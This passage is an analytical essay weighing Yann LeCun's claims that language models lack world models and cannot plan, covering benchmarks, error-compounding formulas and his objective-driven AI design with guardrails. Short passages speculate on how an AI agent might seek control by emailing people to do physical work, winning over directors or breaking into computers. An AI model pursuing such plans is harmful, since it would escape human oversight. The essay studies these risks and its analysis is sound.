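The lower estimates of how much data the eyes send the brain are probably more accurate. Kristin Koch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 megabits a second. Two eyes would send about 2.5 megabytes a second. The correction removed most of the child's lead over language models in data received, but LeCun still says that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

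A more basic problem is that bytes don't measure how much anyone learns. Fridman suggested to LeCun that language is already highly compressed. The sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke." takes up 39 bytes. Two seconds of watching it happen takes up four million at LeCun's rate. The visual data includes more detail, such as how the glass turned and where the pieces went, but surely not a hundred thousand times more that is worth knowing.

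LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but replies that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. He may well be right, since there would be nothing to learn if every frame were unrelated to the last. However, this is an argument about the kind of data, and it undermines the byte count because redundant bytes add little.

LeCun's own research makes the count look even less important. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the summary of a paper on V-JEPA 2, a video model from his laboratory at Meta. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It can guide a robot arm to pick things up and put them down, but it is far less capable than a four-year-old.

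A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* wanted any such comparison to include blind and deafblind people, and to count the images that current models train on. People blind from birth receive far less than 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerve, yet they learn by touching and moving things that a cup will fall if they let go of it. Their example supports LeCun's claims about acting in the world more than his claims about watching it.

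### The object on the pushed table

In the 2022 episode, LeCun made a prediction that anyone with a chatbot can check. He told Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, it is obvious to you that the object will move too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

About a year later, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which handled questions of this sort easily, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

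In LeCun's defence, GPT-4 could accept images, so it was not a pure text model, and by then the internet contained a transcript of him explaining the answer. One correct answer also doesn't rule out the general weakness he describes in his interview with Manyika. He says companies train their models on common questions, but the supply of uncommon ones is endless, and a system that seemed amazingly smart can suddenly look stupid when somebody changes the wording.

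I don't think this rescues the prediction. He didn't say that models would be unreliable about tables. He said that the information wasn't in the text, and this was the mistake. Hardly anyone writes down that objects move with the table beneath them, but people do write about waiters carrying trays, cups sliding about on ships and conjurors whipping away tablecloths. A model that has to predict the next word in all those passages can pick up the rule that they have in common, along with its exceptions. (If you jerk the table hard enough, the object does stay behind.)

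LeCun has since become a little more cautious. When Fridman asked him in 2024 whether a system could build a world model by predicting words, he answered "most probably no".

### Three meanings of "has a world model"

Answering a question about a table doesn't prove that a system has a world model either, and people on both sides use the phrase for at least three different things:

- **Tracking a state:** somewhere inside the system is a usable record of the situation that its inputs describe, such as the positions on a board.
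- **Knowing the law:** the system has found the underlying rule that produces what it observes, and applies it to new problems.
- **Predicting the results of actions:** the system can tell what will happen if it does something, including in a situation it has never met. This is LeCun's own meaning.

Evidence that models can track a state counts against the view that next-token prediction yields only shallow word associations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same general type as ChatGPT on Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. The network saw 20 million games only as lists of moves, and nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. It still learned to make legal moves about 99.99% of the time.

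The researchers then trained a probe, a much smaller network that reads the main network's internal activity, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network. A probe might find information that the main network contains but doesn't use, so they also altered the internal activity to change the colour of a disc. The network's next moves were then mostly legal for the altered board, which showed that it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

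Othello has 64 squares and perfectly reliable rules, so it is much simpler than a kitchen. But full-sized language models provide some similar evidence. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) used probes on Meta's Llama 2 to recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places from their names. This shows that prediction can produce an internal record of a world that the system has never seen.

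LeCun has good support for doubting that models learn the physical laws behind what they predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in about ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted where the planets would go next almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravity also gives the force on each planet, so the researchers trained the network a little further on forces and looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it differed for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned many local tricks for extending an orbit without learning the law of gravity.

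They also gave several leading LLMs a set of force measurements and asked for the missing ones. Newton's law must have appeared thousands of times in the training data, but these models didn't apply it either.

Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. When they briefly trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Li's probe had plenty of data to find the board, while Vafa's method shows what a network relies on when it has little data. That seems to be whatever was enough to predict the next move.

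LeCun can cite this result, but with some care. The orbit network learned from exact coordinates, so the limits of language did not cause its failure. The failure fits better with another of his views, that a system has to find the right abstract description before prediction teaches it anything deep. His example is also the planets, whose odd backward movements became simple once people put the Sun in the middle. But a system can do a lot in the world without knowing its laws. People predicted eclipses for many centuries before Newton, and a house cat would do no better on the force test than the network did.

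The evidence on whether language models can predict the results of actions is mixed and quickly going out of date. One way to test their grasp of physics is to borrow from research on infants, who stare longer at events that should be impossible. Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta (2025) did this in *IntPhys 2*, a set of computer-generated videos. In some of them, an object vanishes behind a screen, changes shape, jumps from one place to another or passes through something solid. The model has to tell the possible events from the impossible ones. People were nearly perfect, while most models scored about 50%, which is what guessing would get.

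Video-trained models also did badly on *IntPhys 2*, so the result isn't a clear win for LeCun. He said at the RAISE Summit that his company's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. Earlier in 2025, Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues had reported that an older Meta video model scored 98% on the first, simpler IntPhys test, where models built on LLMs scored close to chance. Most of that advantage disappeared on the harder scenes in *IntPhys 2*. The models it tested date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best models. The test also involves watching rather than acting, so it tests the unconditional kind of world model.

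ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to LeCun's definition. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, played without instructions. To win, players have to try actions, see how the grid responds, work out the rules and the goal, and then use what they have learned. The score also depends on how many actions they take, so blind trial and error earns very little. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at release scored 0.5%.

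This was an excellent illustration of LeCun's point, but it lasted less than six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It passes on each new screen, returns the model's move and manages the record of what has happened so far. The foundation got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and uses that score for comparisons. The 99.9% came on the same day from a second harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The gap between the two scores is therefore not progress over time, and it would be wrong to compare the 99.9% with the 0.5% from March.

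If better record-keeping takes a model from 63% to nearly 100%, the model could probably already work out most of the rules but was losing track of them. LeCun lists persistent memory among the things LLMs lack, so he could cite the 63% as confirmation. He would then have to accept that ordinary software can supply some of what is missing.

He has two better replies. The games take place on a grid where the same action reliably has the same effect, and he has never denied that machines are good at chess. He could also say that the latest systems aren't LLMs in his sense. In the interview with Manyika, he says that some systems that generate many candidate answers and select among them are "no longer pure LLMs". That is a reasonable technical distinction, but it makes his claim much less comforting, because people who worry about AI are worried about the systems companies build, including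 those that aren't pure LLMs.

By LeCun's own definition, the evidence answers only part of the question. Systems developed from language models can learn how a simple, unfamiliar, artificial world responds to their actions. Nobody has shown that they can do the same in a kitchen, and no robot can clear the table and load the dishwasher like a ten-year-old, which suggests that they can't yet.

### Whether a system without a world model is harmless

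If LeCun is right about how little today's agents understand, that limitation could itself be a danger, as he acknowledged in the Brown University lecture. He said that almost none of these agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that choosing actions in that way "might be dangerous".

He is describing accidents, not a takeover. A machine that can't foresee how people will respond would be bad at taking over, so the missing world model does offer some protection, but only against plans that depend on knowledge the machine lacks. An agent that works through a computer rarely needs to know how a cup falls. It works mostly with text, such as files, error messages and emails, and the results of its actions come back as text too. LeCun already makes an exception for software when he says that AI only replays what people know. If a plan required physical work, the agent could email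 requests to people, who understand the physical world well and often do what an email asks.

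## Whether language models can plan over many steps

An agent that gets people to do its physical work by email must still follow a plan over many steps. LeCun, who thinks of planning as a search for the right actions, doubts that a language model can do this. In May 2026 he still gave "can't plan" as one of his reasons for calling LLMs a dead end, according to the description of Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026), a podcast interview. If he is right, a system built on an LLM might do damage, but it would fail to carry out any long scheme to gain control.

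LeCun gives two technical reasons for doubting that LLMs can plan over many steps: they do the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question, and their errors accumulate as they write. The first reason is about working out what to do, and the second is mostly about doing it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls these planning and execution. A model could start with a perfect plan and still make a mistake at step 400.

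### The same computation for every token

An LLM produces each token by passing the text so far once through a fixed stack of layers. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the computation behind an answer is therefore the size of the network, with its 36 or 92 layers, multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer. (Later tokens take slightly more computation because there is more earlier text to process.) A one-word answer gets one pass, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that people think longer about hard questions, and he thinks it makes no sense for a machine not to.

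Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of five-letter words with a number beside each, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. The models only had to look up the numbers and add them, with nothing to plan or remember. When they had to answer immediately, none could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest models that anyone could download and run at the time.

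LeCun's description is right, and the limit is severe. But his description also includes a way around it, because the computation grows with the number of tokens. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working before answering "yes" gets a thousand passes instead of one. Whether that helps depends on his second claim, since every extra token is another chance to go wrong.

### The error formula

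LeCun presented the second claim in March 2023, at a debate at New York University, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive means that the model chooses each token on the basis of the ones before it, including those it wrote itself. He then posted the argument online, and 基素, in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces it:

P(an answer of *n* tokens is correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Here *e* is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. To get the whole answer right, the model has to avoid this *n* times in a row. If *e* is 0.01, it succeeds about 37% of the time at 100 tokens and 0.004% of the time at 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). LeCun wrote that training can make *e* smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He still called these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at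 nyu seminar*.

Some evidence supported him. A language model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured how this affected models of the GPT-2 generation and found that errors accumulated as the text got longer. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* saw something similar when he had GPT-4 play chess. After about two dozen legal moves, it lost track of its king and rooks, and the next three moves it suggested were all illegal.

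The formula depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out. The error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". The assumption about recovery matters even more. Suppose the model catches and corrects 99% of its errors, so that only one token in 10,000 does lasting damage:

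| Length of answer | 1% error rate, nothing corrected | 1% error rate, 99% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | Practically zero | 37% |

The probability of staying correct still falls exponentially, but it takes a hundred times as many tokens to fall as far. Miranda suggests replacing the exponential model with one in which the text is either on track or off track, and can return. If each step has a 1% chance of leaving the track and a 10% chance of getting back onto it, the probability of being on track settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and stays there however long the text becomes. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no results. It fits a draft or a program, which the language model can repair, much better than a job in which one wrong step is final.

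The value of *e* also depends on whether a correct answer may include a mistake that the model then corrects. If it may, such mistakes don't count toward *e*, and its true value could be tiny. LeCun's argument works for any value above zero, so the equation is compatible with a model that collapses after a paragraph and with one that writes a flawless book. Nobody can test the equation in that form, but people can test the prediction he drew from it, that these models are doomed.

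### How errors accumulate in practice

Sinha and colleagues also ran their adding task over many turns, giving the models one new word each turn and having them keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Under the formula, a model with 99% accuracy per turn would have an even chance of making no errors in 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

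The model's accuracy on each turn was getting worse. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the conversation record as if the model had given them. The more errors they inserted, the more often the model made a new one at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to follow a page of wrong sums with more wrong sums. Making the models larger didn't fix this.

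*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. On tasks that repeat one simple operation, errors accumulated faster than predicted by LeCun's formula, which assumes errors are independent. Accuracy fell sharply, typically between 10 and 300 repetitions.

For ordinary writing it may be too pessimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on anything far back, such as which person "she" refers to, or whether a claim fits one made earlier. The rest mostly follow from grammar and the nearby words. Their formula gives the two groups separate error rates:

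P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* is the number of key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others are never wrong, the model gets it right about 40% of the time instead of 0.004%.

That is a big improvement, but if 9% of tokens are key at every length, the decay is still exponential, only eleven times slower than LeCun's. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text, or stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, arguing that even a book depends on a limited number of decisions. They call their work a synthesis of other people's results, and they haven't fitted the formula to data.

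Sinha and colleagues make a more damaging use of LeCun's own equation. Turned round, it gives the length *H* at which a model with step accuracy *p* succeeds half the time:

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

*H*, the length of the longest task the model can feasibly complete, is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single questions, makes that task ten times longer. The formula therefore implies that small gains in accuracy will eventually make much longer tasks feasible, although LeCun took it as proof of a dead end.

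### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Companies train it by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This affects both of LeCun's claims, because the model can use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens, and it can use some of those tokens to review what it has written.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the second point in 2023, before companies sold such models. LLMs could already write a wrong answer partway through a monologue and then correct it, so the probability of error had risen and then fallen. Razied, another participant in the same discussion, defended LeCun. He argued that a model that only imitates people will drift into situations its training never covered, and that teaching it to recover would require a collection of its mistakes and their corrections many times bigger than the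 internet. That was a reasonable objection to training by imitation, but companies have since got round it by training models on the models' own attempts, including the mistakes.

Models trained to reason did far better on the adding task. DeepSeek-V3 could not handle even four words at once, while R1, which DeepSeek made by further training the same network to reason, handled over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5 could be right 80% of the time at that length only if it made no more than about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 also showed no self-conditioning. They were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues don't know whether this is because of the training or because the models don't see their earlier reasoning and so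 start each turn fresh. They also warn that success at adding numbers is necessary for long real tasks but far from sufficient.

In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that many systems over the next few years would plan their answers before giving them. He also said that their design would be extremely different from that of autoregressive LLMs, and he was wrong about this. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, six months later, and R1 followed in January 2025. R1 can plan its answers even though it still produces one token after another, each based on those before it, which LeCun thought would prevent such planning.

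LeCun doesn't accept that language models reason properly. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that writing out the steps is a "very, very inefficient way" of pushing a token predictor towards reasoning. (Gamble discloses that AMI Labs is a portfolio company of the investment firm Zetta.) In his interview with Manyika, he said that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are doing a "very primitive" kind of search. He would rather search among abstract representations of the situation than among strings of words, because a computer can improve such a representation gradually instead of writing out thousands of complete attempts and discarding most of them.

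LeCun may be right that this kind of search takes a lot of computation, but even a primitive search can help a lot. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment with the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary prompting, and 74% when a surrounding program made it explore several lines of working and drop the unpromising ones. Calling the method "inefficient" is a much weaker criticism than calling it "doomed", and the criticism weakens further as computation gets cheaper.

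LeCun's broader claim, that LLMs can't plan, is harder to assess because he can always say that a system that plans isn't an LLM. His rule that systems which search are not pure LLMs fits the Game of 24 program, but R1 doesn't need a second network to choose among its answers. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him in July 2025 whether LLMs would never reach human intelligence, he replied that "something will get there", and that by then we would not be able to call it an LLM. If so, no success by a language model could count against him. To make the claim testable, he would need to name in advance a task, its length, and a year in which a token predictor will still fail at it.

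### Longer software tasks and harder mathematics

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. It gives agents a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in the same month as LeCun's slide, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR later found an error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

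LeCun's formula fits these results only if the chance of a fatal error in each minute of work fell more than 200-fold in three years. He did accept that training would reduce *e*, so the results don't contradict the equation, but they are hard to reconcile with calling the technology "doomed".

The results look less impressive at a higher standard of reliability. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 27 minutes at 80%. LeCun could fairly point out that an employee who fails one in five half-hour jobs needs a lot of supervision. But his formula, which assumes a constant error rate, doesn't explain the gap. It predicts that the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)), or 93 minutes. The model fails more short tasks than the formula predicts, but its success rate then falls more slowly as tasks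 get longer. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for the model. Some short tasks probably contain something it can't do, while some long ones are tedious for people but easy for a machine.

FrontierMath, a set of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, tests difficulty more than length. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in a large share of the whole benchmark and issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, and then solved the only problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed, but that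 can't account for most of the rise.

FrontierMath checks only final answers, so a model can sometimes reach the right one through shaky reasoning. A complete proof, such as the one of the Riemann hypothesis, must be correct at every step, because a single error invalidates everything that depends on it. If errors accumulated as LeCun's formula implies, language models should have failed most badly at long proofs.

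### Why mathematics and software are exceptions

LeCun conceded part of this in Seoul in October 2026, when he exempted mathematics and software from his remark that AI only replays what people know, as 박 reported. In July 2025 he had already called mathematics a special case, "or perhaps coding", because people do it on paper and not just in their heads. He later told Gamble that he believes in language models for both, since reasoning in these fields is more or less symbol manipulation.

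LeCun argued in Seoul that predicting the next token works well for predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable than language. In reply to those who expect this success to carry over, he again pointed to the lack of capable robots and fully self-driving cars, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He concluded that language "turns out to be easy" and the real world does not.

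LeCun gave Manyika a better explanation than predictability, which doesn't easily account for a proof that nobody found for more than 160 years. A computer can run a program and check a mathematical proof, so a system can rate its own work. A company can then train a model on millions of attempts without paying anyone to mark them, and an agent can find out at step 40 that step 39 failed. This makes the 99% in the right-hand column of the table above easier to reach in programming and mathematics.

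The concession therefore weakens LeCun's argument more than he admits. Proofs and cooking recipes are both sequences of tokens, so if producing tokens one at a time were the fatal flaw, a model would fail at both. He can still fairly say that language models are unreliable where nothing checks their steps, or where a mistake can't be undone, as in a car crash. His remedy is a world model that would catch the mistake before the machine acts.

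Tasks done on a computer can also lack a quick check and involve mistakes that can't be undone. An agent trying to win over a company's directors would wait weeks to learn whether its approach was working, and it couldn't take back a clumsy email. Breaking into a computer is more like mathematics, because the agent can see at once whether an attempt has worked and can usually try another if it hasn't.

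## How objective-driven AI is meant to work

In objective-driven AI, LeCun's proposed design, a machine predicts the results of several possible plans, scores each result, and carries out the plan with the best score.

LeCun published the design in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). The paper proposed a machine that nobody had built. LeCun wrote that almost all of the paper's ideas came from other people and that he was suggesting how to combine them. Control engineers, for example, have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. They usually write the model's equations themselves, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn its model from what it observes. The machine would also learn part of the cost function it uses to score results.

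### The six modules

Suppose a household robot has to carry a kitchen knife from the counter to the sink while someone is standing in the kitchen. LeCun divides the work among six modules:

- Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a compact description of the current state of the world. It keeps what the task requires, such as the positions of the knife, the person and the sink.
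- The world model predicts how that state will change if the robot takes a particular action. It also fills in what the sensors miss, such as the person's legs behind the counter.
- The cost module gives any state a single number, which is high if the state is bad. LeCun calls this number the energy, and the machine's overall aim is to keep it low.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
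- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Safety depends mainly on the cost module, which has a fixed part and a trained part. The fixed part, the intrinsic cost, measures how bad a state is at that moment. LeCun says it should rise for things like pain, extreme heat and "wielding dangerous tools". It might be low when a robot stands up or perceives joy in the people nearby.

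LeCun wrote that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the machine's behaviour could drift. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 debate, in which he agreed with Russell that people must be able to revise a machine's objectives. Perhaps he meant to exempt the machine's makers from this rule.

The trained part, the critic, predicts how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. To train it, the system takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost a little later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between the critic's prediction and that cost. If the robot has often bumped into people in a certain doorway, the critic learns to predict a high cost for approaching it. The robot can then avoid collisions there without the heavy computation of running its world model far into the future.

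The total cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is one of the *k* fixed drives, each TC is one of the *l* trained critics, and the *u*s and *v*s are their weights. The configurator sets the weights so that the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times, which means a fixed drive's influence on behaviour can change.

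For robots, the fixed drives would include counterparts of pain, hunger and "instinctive fears", which would respond to things like overheating or a low battery. LeCun usually reassures people that machines lack animal drives unless somebody builds them in, but here he proposes building some in. A drive to avoid running out of power is still very different from a desire to rule people.

The configurator is the vaguest of the six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which previewed the design four months before the paper, said that researchers still had to work out how to build and train the configurator, exactly how to train the critic, and how to use the memory.

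### One decision, from camera image to movement

In the 2022 paper, a planned decision takes seven steps. For the robot with the knife, they would go like this:

1. Perception encodes the camera image *x* as a state, s(0) = Enc(x), and the cost module records the cost of that state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a(0), a(1) and so on. Its first attempt may be poor, such as walking straight at the sink with the blade pointing forwards.
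3. The world model predicts the state after each action. It feeds each prediction back in to get the next one.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total. The system repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has found a good plan.
6. The robot carries out only the first action, or the first few, and then starts again with a new image.
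7. Memory stores the states and costs, which the system can use later to train the critic.

The actor searches in the fifth step. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a tiny change in any action would change the total cost. The actor can then nudge all the actions at once to lower that cost. When the choices are separate, such as left or right, the actor has to use other kinds of search.

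In the sixth step, the robot throws away most of the plan so that it doesn't keep acting on bad predictions. If the person steps backwards, the robot sees this in the next image and plans again.

Planning like this is slow, so LeCun's design also includes reflexes. He calls planning Mode-2 and reflexes Mode-1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 2 and System 1. A reflex goes straight from the perceived state to an action, without using the world model or the cost module. The system learns reflexes by training a separate network to copy many planned decisions, much as a driver learns to change gears without thinking. If the robot carried knives by reflex, its safety would depend on how accurately the reflex had copied safe plans.

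LeCun later emphasised planning. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for his Brown University lecture, he writes that going directly from state to action is how LLM-based agents work "(or don't work)". The systems at his company, AMI Labs, are supposed to plan instead.

Long tasks need several levels of planning. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the machine minimises its distance to Paris and finds that it has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the objective for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. This continues down to muscle movements. The upper levels predict further ahead but in less detail. The machine could not plan the whole trip as a single sequence of muscle movements, because no world model could accurately predict their effects for that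 long.

### The planning objective

By March 2024, LeCun was dividing the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and a guardrail objective. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, defines the guardrails as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". They apply to every state along the way as well as to the final one, because a knife that ends up safely in the sink may have passed a centimetre from someone's face.

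Written with strict guardrails, the machine's problem is to choose actions a(0), a(1), …, a(T−1) that

minimise Cₜₐₛₖ(s(1)) + Cₜₐₛₖ(s(2)) + … + Cₜₐₛₖ(s(T))

subject to Gᵢ(s(t)) ≤ Lᵢ for every guardrail *i* and every step *t* from 1 to *T*

where s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

The symbols mean the following:

- *t* counts the steps and *T* is the number of steps the machine plans ahead.
- s(t) is the state at step *t*. The state s(0) comes from perception, and the later ones are predictions.
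- a(t) is the action at step *t*.
- Pred is the world model.
- Cₜₐₛₖ(s(t)) is the task cost of a state, which falls as the machine gets closer to its goal.
- Gᵢ(s(t)) is the cost that guardrail *i* gives to a state, and Lᵢ is the highest value that the designers allow.

A designer could instead add the guardrails to the task cost as penalties. With one guardrail *G* and a weight *w*, the machine would then

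minimise the sum over all steps of Cₜₐₛₖ(s(t)) + w × G(s(t))

LeCun has described guardrails both as objectives to be weighed against the task and as constraints on it. The formula in the 2022 paper is a weighted sum, and in the Harvard slides the machine finds actions that minimise the task and guardrail objectives together. But in his Brown slides it accomplishes a task "subject to safety guardrails", and mathematicians use "subject to" to introduce a constraint. He used the same phrase in a reply to Hinton, reported by Crest Africa, when he proposed to "hardwire the architecture" so that AI systems can only take actions that complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. One guardrail he gave as an example was "don't run people over".

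### A robot with a kitchen knife

Some invented numbers show why it matters which version engineers build. Suppose the robot has found three plans:

- Plan A goes straight past the person and takes 4 seconds.
- Plan B goes round the far side of the table, with the blade pointing down, and takes 9 seconds.
- Plan C waits for the person to leave and takes 20 seconds.

The task cost is 1 per second. The guardrail cost rates the danger to the person from 0 to 10. To keep the arithmetic short, each plan gets a single value for its most dangerous moment. The designers have set the limit at 3.

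| | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total, penalty weight 1 | Total, penalty weight 2 | Total, weight 2, task five times as urgent | Allowed under a limit of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: straight past | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 32 | No |
| Plan B: round the table | 9 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 49 | Yes |
| Plan C: wait | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Plan chosen | | | A | B | A | B |

With a penalty weight of 1, the robot takes the dangerous route, because saving five seconds is worth slightly more than the extra danger. Doubling the weight fixes this. But if someone then tells the robot to hurry, raising the cost of each second from 1 to 5, it goes straight past the person again. With these three plans, it chooses the dangerous route whenever the cost of a second is more than 0.8 times the penalty weight. Whatever weight the designers pick, an urgent enough task or a large enough reward for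 speed can outweigh it. In the 2022 design, the weight might also change from one task to the next, since the configurator sets it.

Under the hard limit, the robot chooses Plan B however urgent the task is. Plan A scores 6, which is over the limit, so the robot rules it out without considering how fast the plan is.

The hard limit has its own drawbacks. In a kitchen so narrow that every plan scores above 3, a robot with penalties would still choose a plan, but a robot with a hard limit has no permitted plan, so its designers have to give it something else to do, such as putting the knife down. The robot also has no reason to be safer than the limit requires, so it would accept a danger of 2.9 over a danger of zero to save a second. Designers can deal with this by combining the two methods, with a penalty below the limit and a ban above it.

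The robot also has to apply the limit when it is unsure what will happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person steps back while the robot is going round the table, which would raise the danger of Plan B from 2 to 8. The average danger is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, so the plan is still under the limit. The worst case is 8, so a robot that plans for the worst has to wait. The Harvard slides allow for either approach. Planning for the worst case is safer, but there is nearly always some conceivable way for a person to get hurt, and a robot that rejected every plan with such a risk would never pick up a knife. Either way, the robot checks predictions, so it can still break the limit if its world model is wrong.

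### How JEPA learns the world model

The robot needs a world model before it can do any of this, and LeCun considers training one perhaps the main obstacle to progress in AI. An obvious method is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. LeCun and his colleagues tried this about ten years ago, and the predictions were blurry. If a person in the video might step left or right and the network has to produce a single picture, it gets the smallest average error by blending the two outcomes, which leaves a faint image of the person on each side.

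Language models can give a probability to every word that might come next because the number of possible words is limited. As LeCun told Manyika, nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame.

His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a description of what comes next instead of the picture itself. Let *x* be a piece of video and *y* what follows. An encoder turns each of them into a list of numbers, sₓ and sᵧ. A predictor then tries to work out sᵧ from sₓ, plus the action *a* if the video shows the machine doing something. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error:

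error = ‖Pred(sₓ, a) − sᵧ‖²

The double bars mean the distance between the predicted list and the real one. Since the encoder is also learning, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature without using the positions of its molecules.

However, the encoder can also reduce the error by leaving out everything. If it produces the same list for every frame, say all zeros, the predictor only has to output zeros and the error is zero. Researchers call this collapse. A robot with a collapsed world model would represent a knife in a drawer and a knife at someone's throat identically. Every plan would have the same predicted cost, so the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

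Researchers can prevent collapse in several ways. An older one, contrastive training, also shows the network mismatched pairs, such as a video and the wrong continuation, and trains it to give them a high error. LeCun thinks this is impractical for long lists of numbers because a pair can be wrong in too many ways.

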